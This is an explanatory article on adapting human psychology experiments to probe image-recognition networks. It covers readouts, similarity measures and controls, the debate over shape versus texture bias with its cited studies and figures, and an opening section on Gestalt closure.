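# Testing artificial vision networks with experiments from human psychology

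## Vision networks and how a psychology experiment is adapted to them

An image-recognition network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn a picture into an output, usually the name of the object shown. Such programs label ordinary photographs very accurately, but their accuracy does not show which features of the photographs they use. Researchers can investigate this with experiments that psychologists originally designed for people. They give the network a controlled set of pictures (three corners that suggest a triangle, say, or a familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour), record its output or internal values, and compare the pattern of results with human data.

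Psychologists were already building small neural networks as models of the mind in the 1980s. Researchers later began applying psychologists' experiments to large networks that engineers had built for other purposes. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether such networks match objects by shape or by colour. They called the approach "artificial cognitive psychology" and knew of only two earlier studies like theirs in machine learning. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024) have since put together pictures for 30 psychological findings, with code for testing networks on them.

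### Layers, embeddings and training

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 150 by 150 pixels has 67,500 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each a large set of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. In a feed-forward network, information moves from pixels to output in a single pass, with no loops back. The final layer of a classifier has one unit per category, and each unit's activation serves as the probability that the picture belongs to that category, such as "hatchet" or "teapot".

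A picture's embedding at a given layer is the list of that layer's activations. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network completes broken figures, mostly using the next-to-last layer of a network called Inception, which gives 2,048 numbers per picture. Each picture is then a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and researchers can calculate the distance between any two. Researchers often choose the next-to-last layer because they assume it holds the most abstract description of the object, but an effect can appear in one layer and vanish in the next.

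In a convolutional network, each unit in an early layer is connected to only a small patch of the picture. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so a detector for vertical edges works in the top left corner just as it does in the middle. Pooling steps between the layers merge neighbouring activations, for example by keeping only the largest, so units in later layers receive information from larger regions of the picture. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* describes a typical early design with eight layers: five that combine convolution with pooling, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from the whole of the previous layer. If a perceptual experiment uses a figure whose parts lie far apart, no unit in the first layers is connected to enough of the picture to respond to the figure as a whole.

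A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others. This last step, called attention, uses weights that the network computes afresh for each image. Opposite corners of an image can therefore affect each other from the first layer on. The standard vision transformer is still a feed-forward network, and the same experiments work on it. Six of the 15 networks that Biscione and colleagues tested were transformers of this general kind.

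Before training, the weights are random numbers. Supervised training shows the network a photograph, compares its output with a human-supplied label, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Kim and colleagues ran their network through it 120 times. Self-supervised training uses tasks built from the photographs instead of human labels, such as rebuilding a picture from a compressed or partly hidden version, or producing similar embeddings for two different crops of the same photograph. Some recent networks fall between these two approaches and learn from images paired with captions from the web.

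None of these methods teaches a network about illusions or grouping, so any human-like effect is a by-product of the architecture and the training photographs. But that inference weakens as training collections grow. Biscione and colleagues point out that the networks with the best scores on a popular brain-comparison benchmark learned from extremely large collections, which may well have contained line drawings. People recognise line drawings the first time they see them, so the test is not the same for a network that has trained on thousands of them.

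### Two aims for one experiment

Some researchers run these experiments to understand the network itself. Ritter and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to sort fruit with a ready-made classifier. A classifier that groups objects by shape would be a problem, because colour often distinguishes one fruit from another. Psychology supplies good hypotheses and well-made stimuli for finding this out, whether or not the network turns out to behave like a human. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) makes a similar case for language models. It argues that psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with physical magnitude, has developed measures of how a mind represents quantities over nearly two centuries, and that these measures can also be used on networks.

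Other researchers want to explain human vision. Kim and colleagues argue roughly that if a network with no built-in rule for completing broken figures comes to complete them after training on photographs, the human tendency to do so need not be innate either. For these researchers, a mismatch with human perception counts against the network as a model. Biscione and colleagues hold that a network offered as a model of human vision should show the illusions people experience, including those nobody can yet explain.

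Many papers use the same data to draw conclusions about both networks and people. Ritter and colleagues, for example, presented their work both as a way to interpret networks and as a candidate account of how children learn words. Measuring a network's behaviour is enough to show that it matches objects by shape more often than by colour. But similar behaviour alone is not enough to support the claim about children, which also needs some reason to think that the behaviour has similar causes in both.

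### The recipe for a probe set

Ritter and colleagues set out a general procedure. The researcher first names a property that the network may be using, which should be one that a person can recognise on sight, even if no program can compute it. The researcher then predicts how the network's responses to certain pictures should differ if it uses this property. To test the prediction, the researcher builds a probe set of images that varies the property while holding other things constant.

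Ordinary photographs cannot show which cue a network uses, because the cues occur together. A cat in a photograph has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network that classified animals by fur alone would still agree with people who go by outline. This is Biscione and colleagues' main criticism of benchmarks that compare networks with people on large collections of unmanipulated images. A network can score highly on such a benchmark even if it recognises objects in a quite different way from people.

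Mirror images make a compact example of the recipe. To people, an object and its left-right reflection look more alike than the object and its upside-down reflection. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, turned this observation into a statement about distances. For each of 50 objects they measured the distance between the embeddings of a left-right mirror pair, d_v (the mirror axis is vertical), and of an upside-down pair, d_h. They then computed

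(d_h − d_v) / (d_h + d_v).

A positive value means the left-right pair lies closer together, as it does for people, and zero means no difference. The probe set isolates this property because both reflections contain the same pixels as the original, only arranged differently. Jacob and colleagues recast many perceptual effects in this way so that they could test for each one in a network that had not been trained on it.

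### What goes missing when the participant is a network

Much of the usual procedure for an experiment with human participants has no counterpart in a vision network. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), for example, 51 people looked at a cross in the centre of a screen while three grey textures appeared around it for 200 milliseconds. Two textures came from one group of images and the third from another, and participants had to pick the odd one out. The display was too brief for them to inspect the textures one by one.

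A feed-forward classifier cannot be told to find the odd one out. Showing it a picture only briefly makes no difference either, because it performs the same fixed series of calculations on every picture. For the same reason it has no reaction time. This is a serious loss, because people hardly ever make mistakes in many perceptual tasks, and the useful information is in how long they take. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people had to find an odd object in an array. They were right 98.8 per cent of the time, so only their reaction times could show much about which objects look alike. These times were consistent between people. Across 496 pairs of objects, the average times of one half of the participants correlated at 0.91 with those of the other half.

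One could train the network to perform the task, but Kim and colleagues object that this complicates the use of existing networks. Any effect found after the extra training may come from the original network or from that training, whereas a human volunteer can do the task after a sentence of explanation.

A person's answer to the same display varies from trial to trial, but a trained network in its ordinary testing mode returns the same activations every time it is shown the same picture. Repeating a picture therefore adds no information, and the variation needed for statistics has to come from different pictures or different networks. However, the researcher can record every unit in every layer and test far more displays than any volunteer would sit through.

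### Four readouts

A network does not respond the way a person does, so the researcher needs a readout, which is a rule that turns the network's activations into something comparable with a human response. Four readouts are in common use.

The simplest readout is the network's own class label. The researcher takes objects from categories that the network has learned, redraws them as silhouettes or dotted outlines, and counts how often the network labels them correctly. Biscione and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the five most probable labels. This method needs nothing beyond the network itself, but it works only for pictures that belong to one of the trained categories, and an ImageNet classifier has no label for an abstract blob. The measure is also coarse. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* notes that classification accuracy is insensitive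 to fine differences among objects of the same class. Two versions of a dog can have quite different embeddings and both be labelled "dog". A wrong label is also hard to interpret, since the network may lack any representation of the outline, or may have one that its final layer does not link to the category.

Nearest-neighbour choice imitates the forced-choice tasks that psychologists give to children. The researcher computes embeddings for a probe picture and for two or more options, and the option closest to the probe counts as the network's choice. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology* (Barrett and Ritter, 2017) describes the version with three objects, in which one option shares the probe's shape and the other its colour. The result is a proportion of choices that can be compared directly with a human proportion. With two options, a network that ignored both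 properties would score near one half. The method assumes that closeness in the chosen layer is the right measure of which objects go together. It also ignores how much closer the chosen option is, so distances of 10.0 and 10.1 produce the same choice as distances of 1 and 50.

A researcher can keep the margin by measuring the similarity of embeddings directly. The prediction is then that one pair should be more similar than another, as with the mirror images. The method works even on pictures that fit no category. It assumes that every unit of the embedding matters equally. This suits comparisons between complete images, but it is a poor choice when the effect concerns a small part of a display, such as one circle among several, because the rest of the picture also affects the similarity.

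In such cases, researchers can train a decoder, a small extra network (often a single layer) that takes the embedding as input and estimates one property. The original network stays frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. To test whether the size of surrounding circles alters the encoded size of a central one, Biscione and colleagues trained decoders to estimate the size of a red circle with white circles scattered randomly around it. They then arranged the white circles in a ring, which misleads people about the red circle's size, and checked whether the decoders erred in the same direction.

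The decoder readout is informative only if what the decoder learned from the neutral training pictures also holds for the critical test pictures. In most of these tests it did not, and for some networks the decoders estimated negative sizes for circles. Biscione and colleagues suspect that the decoders were too simple or had too little training. Negative size estimates are not evidence for or against the illusion. Even a decoder that works well shows only that the layer contains the information, which the network itself may not use.

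### Cosine and Euclidean measures

Two of these readouts, nearest-neighbour choice and embedding similarity, depend on how closeness is measured. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each dimension. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists of numbers, seen as arrows from the origin. It is calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

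The measures can disagree, as in this invented example with two units instead of 2,048. The probe has the embedding (3, 4), option A has (6, 8) and option B has (4, 3). Their arrows have lengths 5, 10 and 5.

| | Cosine similarity to the probe | Euclidean distance from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Option A (6, 8) | (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1.00 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| Option B (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | √(1 + 1) = 1.41 |

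A is the better match to the probe by cosine similarity, but B is the better match by Euclidean distance. The measures disagree because A has the probe's pattern of activation at double the strength, and only Euclidean distance takes overall strength into account. If A shared the probe's shape and B its colour, the same network on the same trial would count as matching by shape under cosine similarity and by colour under Euclidean distance.

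The right measure depends on whether activation strength carries information that people would use. Brighter images, for instance, tend to produce larger activations, and a researcher may not want brightness to decide the outcome. In practice the choice often makes little difference, but a researcher has to run both measures to find out. Ritter and colleagues tested Inception with both and found qualitatively similar results. Jacob and colleagues, who report Euclidean distances, found much the same with other metrics.

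### From embedding distance to human difficulty

Comparing a network with people requires a linking assumption, a claim that connects a quantity in the network, such as the distance between two embeddings, with a quantity in people, such as reaction time. The usual assumption is that the closer two pictures lie in the embedding, the harder people should find it to tell them apart, so they should take longer and make more errors. Kim and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. To make a network perform a visual search task, they would have had to invent an account of how it forms and starts a response. They claim instead that difficulty depends on the similarity of internal representations, under any sensible process for reading those representations out.

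For people, the link between time and similarity has independent support. *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* recommends measuring how different two objects look by having people search for an odd item, with one divided by the reaction time as the distance. This is because a searcher accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. If the evidence is twice as strong, it reaches the threshold in half the time, so the inverse of the time is proportional to the strength. The older method was to ask people to rate the difference with a number. They then have to invent their own scale, and they may rate what the objects mean or what they are called rather than how they look.

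*Predicting how surface texture and shape combine in the human visual system* raises two objections to the inverse measure. The same pair of objects gets a different value when the display contains more items, and reaction time includes the time needed to choose and press a key. For example, if the key press always takes 0.3 seconds and the search takes 0.3 seconds for an easy pair and 0.9 for a hard one, the evidence is three times as strong for the easy pair. But the recorded times are 0.6 and 1.2 seconds, so the inverse measure makes the easy pair only twice as distinct. Because the added time changes the ratio between the pairs but not their order, predictions of which pair will be harder are more reliable than predictions of how much harder.

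The part of the assumption that concerns the network is less well supported, because people's sense of similarity may not behave like a distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people weigh the features two objects share against the features that only one of them has. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) builds this rule into a network layer in place of the usual geometric comparison. Under Tversky's rule, similarity can depend on which object is the point of reference, whereas a Euclidean distance or a cosine is the same in both directions.

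### Controls

Even with a good readout, a network can produce the predicted pattern for an uninteresting reason, most commonly an unintended difference between the pictures. A complete triangle shares more pixels with three corners in their proper places than with three corners turned at random, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would appear to "complete" the figure. Kim and colleagues removed this advantage by rotating and shifting the complete triangle relative to the fragments. They also compared only pictures with the same background colour, because brightness affects activations. Experimenters can easily overlook such confounds because they see the stimuli as humans do. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows in a case study how this human point of view can bias the interpretation of a result.

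Comparing a trained network with a second network that has the same architecture but random weights shows whether training contributed to an effect. In the mirror-image test by Jacob and colleagues, the index rose from layer to layer in the trained network but not in the untrained one, which suggests that training produced the effect. But an untrained network can also pass a test trivially. In the higher visual areas of monkeys, a neuron's response to two objects together is roughly the average of its responses to each alone, or 0.50 times their sum. The figure was 0.60 for the trained network and exactly 0.50 for the untrained one. Jacob and colleagues found that the untrained network's activations for any two natural images correlated at about 0.98. Because it responded to all images in nearly the same way, its response to two objects together was necessarily close to the average of its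 responses to each alone.

It also helps to test the measure on networks for which the answer is already known. Kim and colleagues trained one small network to put complete triangles and well-placed corners in the same class, and another to classify images only by whether the background was black or white. As expected, their measure of completion was positive for the first network and zero for the second.

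One trained network is also a sample of one. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and different seeds lead to different networks. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, changed only the starting weights and found substantial differences in the intermediate and later layers, although the networks classified about equally well. Ritter and colleagues found differences in behaviour too. Their 15 copies of one architecture reached almost identical accuracy but differed markedly in how often they matched by shape. Barrett and Ritter compare this to psychology, where researchers have learned not to base a conclusion on a single subject.

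Even with several seeds, the usual statistics can mislead, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant when thousands of pictures take the place of participants. Biscione and colleagues found that the vast majority of their comparisons were highly significant, with large standardised effects, some in the same direction as in humans and some in the opposite direction. A network also has many layers, so searching for the layer with the largest effect will usually find something. Biscione and colleagues reported that layer in their main results, since their readers would expect it, but they also plotted every layer. In those plots, several of the apparent matches with human vision shrank to small differences that appeared and disappeared from one layer to the next.

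## Shape, colour and texture in categorisation

Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a 1988 experiment in which the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied how children decide which objects a new word applies to. A researcher called a wooden object a "dax", an invented word, and then brought out other objects. Some had the same shape but were a different size, or were made of cloth or sponge. Others had the same size and material but a different shape. The researcher asked either "is this a dax?" about one object or "which of these is a dax?" about two. The children mostly extended the word to objects of the same shape, and so did adults in later experiments.

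Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. In *Lessons from the Shape Bias*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues treat the task as a measure of what children know about nouns, namely whether they apply a new name to other objects systematically and much as adults do. An image-recognition network has no new word to extend, so versions of the task for networks drop the naming and keep the conflict between shape and another property.

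### Shape against colour

Ritter and colleagues turned the task into triples of pictures: a probe, which played the part of the dax, a shape match and a colour match. The network's answer was its nearest-neighbour choice between the two matches. The score is

shape bias (against colour) = triples on which the network chose the shape match / all triples.

The network Inception, trained on ImageNet, had a shape bias score of 0.68 on pictures of objects from psychology laboratories and 0.97 on pictures from the web. It favoured shape in both cases, but much more strongly with the web pictures. One possible reason is that a web picture with the same shape as the probe often shows the same kind of object. A network trained to sort objects into categories would place those two pictures close together even without a general preference for shape.

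The shape bias also depended on the starting weights. Across 15 copies trained from different seeds, it averaged 0.628 with a standard deviation of 0.049. The 0.68 from the single network is about one standard deviation above that average, so another seed could easily have given 0.60. The correlations between accuracy and shape bias were 0.15 and −0.06, but this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With 15 networks, only a correlation above about 0.5 would be distinguishable from chance, and accuracy barely varied, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

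### Shape against texture

For a time, most evidence suggested that networks recognise objects by shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that networks trained on photographs became sensitive to very small differences in shape and could explain people's shape judgements on several sets of pictures. The results of Ritter and colleagues also supported this view.

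Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, then tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with texture instead of colour as the competing cue. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, by combining 160 photographs of objects on a white background with 48 pictures of textures. All four networks in the study had labelled every source image correctly.

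The mixing method, called style transfer, uses a trained network to define both cues. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the network's activations resemble those for the object photograph, while the correlations between its features resemble those for the texture picture. A feature here is one of a layer's detectors, such as a detector for vertical edges. The correlations form a table called a Gram matrix, with entries

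G_ij = Σ_m F_im F_jm,

where F_im is the activation of feature i at position m. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which features occur together but loses where they occur.

People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern intended to limit further processing in the brain. They then picked one of 16 categories. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told participants that there was no right answer. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels onto the same 16 categories. The percentages in the table are based only on answers that named one of the two categories in the picture.

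| | Shape category | Texture category |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

A simpler way to test for shape is to remove the texture. Geirhos and colleagues also tried this, and the networks were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and even further behind on edge drawings. However, networks often fail on any picture that looks unlike their training photographs, so these failures are weak evidence about shape in particular. Geirhos and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with the cue-conflict images, which keep more natural image statistics.

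GoogLeNet belongs to the same Inception family as the network that Ritter and colleagues tested, but the two sets of results are compatible because a network can favour shape over colour and texture over shape. Colour seems to be a weak cue for such networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a ResNet-50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy when they converted the photographs to greyscale. So a network's shape bias means little unless the competing cue is named. The two experiments also used different readouts, embedding distance in one and class labels in the other, so their scores would not be on the same scale even if the competing cue had been the same.

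Networks may rely on texture partly because it is enough to classify most of the training photographs correctly. Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets, networks whose units each receive information from only a small window of the picture. With a window of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its five most probable answers 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose units receive information from a wider area.

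### What the ratio leaves out

The usual score for cue-conflict images is

shape bias (against texture) = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices).

The calculation excludes answers that name neither category. The table shows the effect on three invented networks, each tested on 100 images.

| | Shape | Texture | Other | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30/80 = 0.375 |
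| Network B | 3 | 5 | 92 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Network C | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

A and B have the same score, although A recognises ten times as many shapes. C's score is twice as high as A's because C is worse at recognising textures; it recognises no more shapes than A does. Anyone who trains a network to raise this score therefore needs to check the shape choices separately.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, make the same objection and add another about the labels. Suppose a network's three most probable labels for a picture are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. If the experiment allows only "cat" and "dog", the answer becomes "cat", and the network gets credit for recognising something it had ranked second. They measured the effect across a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. With all 1,000 labels allowed, the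 networks' top answers matched the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. These averages give a shape bias of 0.16 with all the labels and 0.40 with the restricted set.

The human score may overstate people's preference for shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people often cannot tell what a texture comes from, some of their 96 per cent preference for shape is an inability to name the texture. Burgert and colleagues also point out that participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of the 16 categories. The icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure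 participants towards shape.

The experiment also biased the networks' results, but towards texture. Style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, measured the effect by removing the texture from the background only. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, this change raised the score about as much as special training against texture did. The original experiment therefore probably overstated people's shape bias and understated the networks', though these effects would have to be large to explain the whole difference between 96 per cent and 22 per cent.

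### Preferring shape and representing a whole object

Even a perfect measure of a network's preference for shape would not show what the network has represented. It might label a picture "cat" from the shape of the pointed ears alone, without representing where the ears are in relation to the legs.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate the effects of shape and texture. They first tested networks on silhouettes filled with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the texture of a golf ball. Shape played some role in how the networks classified artefacts but little or none for animals. The networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings, which people recognise easily, but they classified some plain silhouettes correctly. This pattern of errors suggested that they were using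 local pieces of contour. To test this, Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later summary from the same group, describes the two alterations. One scrambled the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. The other changed the edges but kept the overall shape. Scrambling impaired people's classification much more than the networks', whereas changing the edges impaired the networks' more.

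Nicholas Baker and James Elder followed this up in 2022 with a simpler change. They cut animal silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This keeps almost all the local contour but gives the animal an impossible body. They concluded that the networks they tested did not capture people's sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues note two weaknesses in the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

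Doshi and colleagues' own test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. They made the pairs with a diffusion model, a program that produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated how to make the picture look more like the first animal and the rearranged picture more like the second. The program then put the second estimate back into the original arrangement, combined it with the first, and used the result to remove some of the noise.

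The score, called the configural shape score, is

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures labelled correctly / all pairs.

There are 72 pairs. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would get both pictures right in about one pair in 81. A network that relied only on which pieces were present would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could never get a pair right. Unlike the cue-conflict ratio, the score cannot rise just because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

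The 86 networks' scores varied widely. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 17 of the 72 pairs right. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned by matching images to captions, got 56, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet (76 and 75 per cent). DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, got 44, and a ResNet-50 got 12. The best networks scored close to human participants, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. BagNets got between one and four pairs right, which rules out solving the task from the small features that appear where two pieces meet.

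A network's bias towards shape over texture is only a rough guide to its configural score. The correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. Three methods known to raise shape bias had little or no effect on the configural score. The configural score also predicted other behaviour better than shape bias did, such as whether a network relies on the object or on its background (a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias).

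Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained only on photographs may fail on them just because of that style. The readouts also differed, with SigLIP choosing the text description that best fitted the picture and the supervised networks using their ImageNet labels. But two results suggest that arrangement does matter. Doshi and colleagues compared embeddings layer by layer and found that, in a ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces remained more similar than two pictures of the same animal through the last layer. In a high-scoring transformer, the pictures of the same animal became the more similar pair in the later layers. They also restricted attention in DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps. Doing this in the middle layers greatly reduced the score,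 whereas cutting off the nearby patches and keeping the distant ones made almost no difference.

The 2018 conclusion that networks do not use global shape therefore does not hold for all feed-forward networks. It still fits a standard ResNet-50 quite well, but not the best transformers of 2025.

### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert and colleagues go further and deny that ordinary convolutional networks were ever biased towards texture. They argue that when two cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is prominent, even if the network rarely needs that cue to classify ordinary photographs. So they weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left.

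The researchers tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

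| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothing | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and almost three quarters when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment made this look like a reliance on texture.

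That conclusion depends on comparing smoothing with shuffling, which are not equally severe. By the paper's own measures, smoothing leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's accuracy much more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces and breaks up any texture whose pattern is larger than a piece. It is safer to compare people with the network, because both saw the same pictures. With smoothed pictures, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20 per cent, so the network still depended on surface detail more than people did.

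Part of the disagreement is about where texture ends and local shape begins. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they accept that it can contain small shapes. A picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture in their experiment, even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would count that outline as local shape. Both groups agree that an older convolutional network can get much of what it needs from small regions, but they disagree about what to call the information in those regions and whether the convolutional design is the cause. The results in the table favour Burgert and colleagues on the second point. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle.

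Training data also affect which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour, and the aerial and satellite networks depended more on texture. This makes sense because a field or a housing estate seen from above has a characteristic pattern but often no characteristic outline.

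Style transfer also may not capture what people mean by texture. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed Gram matrices from 12 networks for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" or "woven". They then grouped the pictures by their Gram matrices and compared these groups with the human ones. The best match captured about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the human classes. So the texture in a cue-conflict image at best approximates texture as people describe it.

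Kim, Lee and colleagues propose a replacement benchmark that avoids style transfer. It takes shapes from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and textures from ten others, such as strawberries. Human agreement was much higher than on the cue-conflict images, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. A network gets a separate score for each cue, based on how high the correct label ranks among all 1,000. A picture scores 1 if the correct label comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/4 if it comes fourth. Separate scores would distinguish networks A and B. But because the shapes and textures come from different categories, the benchmark measures how well a network can use each cue where that cue is most helpful. It doesn't directly show which cue determines a network's answer when both are present in one object, which was the original question.

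### Training networks to use shape

If training causes much of the bias, different training should change it. Geirhos and colleagues were the first to show this on a large scale. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent after ordinary training. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced the bias mainly to how networks are trained, according to the summary by Burgert and colleagues. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), networks trained on line drawings before colour photographs made more decisions by shape than networks trained on photographs alone.

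Newborn babies see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their vision sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 and used them to imitate this development in the training pictures. Early in training, the pictures were blurred and nearly grey. The program also removed faint detail by breaking each picture down into coarse and fine wave patterns and deleting those below a certain strength. All three restrictions eased as the simulated age increased. The tests always used ordinary sharp pictures.

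On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 with normal training had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63 per cent. The most shape-focused version of the method raised the bias to 0.90, within the human range. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the normal network, at 65 per cent. The shape bias was lower when Lu and colleagues used the same degradations but with the ages in shuffled order.

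They also tested the three restrictions separately. Reduced contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three together. The result was unexpected because earlier studies had concentrated on blur. Their explanation is that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones, even when coarse, carry little more than texture.

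These numbers call for some caution because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and chose among them by shape bias itself, and because many of the comparisons use a single trained network. The chosen settings did, however, work on other datasets and eight other architectures without further tuning. Ritter and colleagues' results varied so much between seeds that a difference of a few hundredths means little, but the rise from 0.34 to 0.90 is far too large to be explained by seed variation.

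The trained network showed a strong shape bias at a simulated age of about 20 months, and Lu and colleagues note that children have one by about two years. These ages are only loosely comparable, because children that young are tested with tasks like the dax experiment, in which they extend a new word to other objects, whereas the network labelled images of familiar categories shown with the wrong texture.

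A shape bias produced by training may also be less robust than the human one. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks new categories of artificial objects that differed in shape and in some other feature. People kept categorising by shape even when the other feature predicted the category better. The networks, even those previously trained to have a shape bias, used the other feature and relied on it more as it became more predictive.

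Lu and colleagues therefore added a test using scenes whose elements together form a large hidden shape, which people spot easily. The test does not set shape against surface texture within a single object. A normally trained ResNet-50 reported the hidden shape in 9 per cent of pictures. The network trained on repainted photographs scored only 14 per cent, despite its high shape bias. Networks given the child-like training scored 36 per cent with its strongest version but only 16 per cent with its mildest, no better than a large vision transformer with ordinary training (17 per cent). Three large models that also handle language did poorly even when told to look for a shape: Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21 per cent, GPT-4o 15 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 12 per cent. Their makers have since replaced all three, so these scores are weak evidence about the newest systems.

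## Closure and whether networks complete broken figures

People can spot the large hidden shape in those scenes only by joining separate pieces into one figure. In the early twentieth century, the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people organise what they see, proposed rules for this kind of joining. One is closure, the tendency to perceive fragments as one complete figure. For example, three corners that point the right way look like a triangle with gaps in its sides, but they look like three unrelated marks if each is rotated in place.

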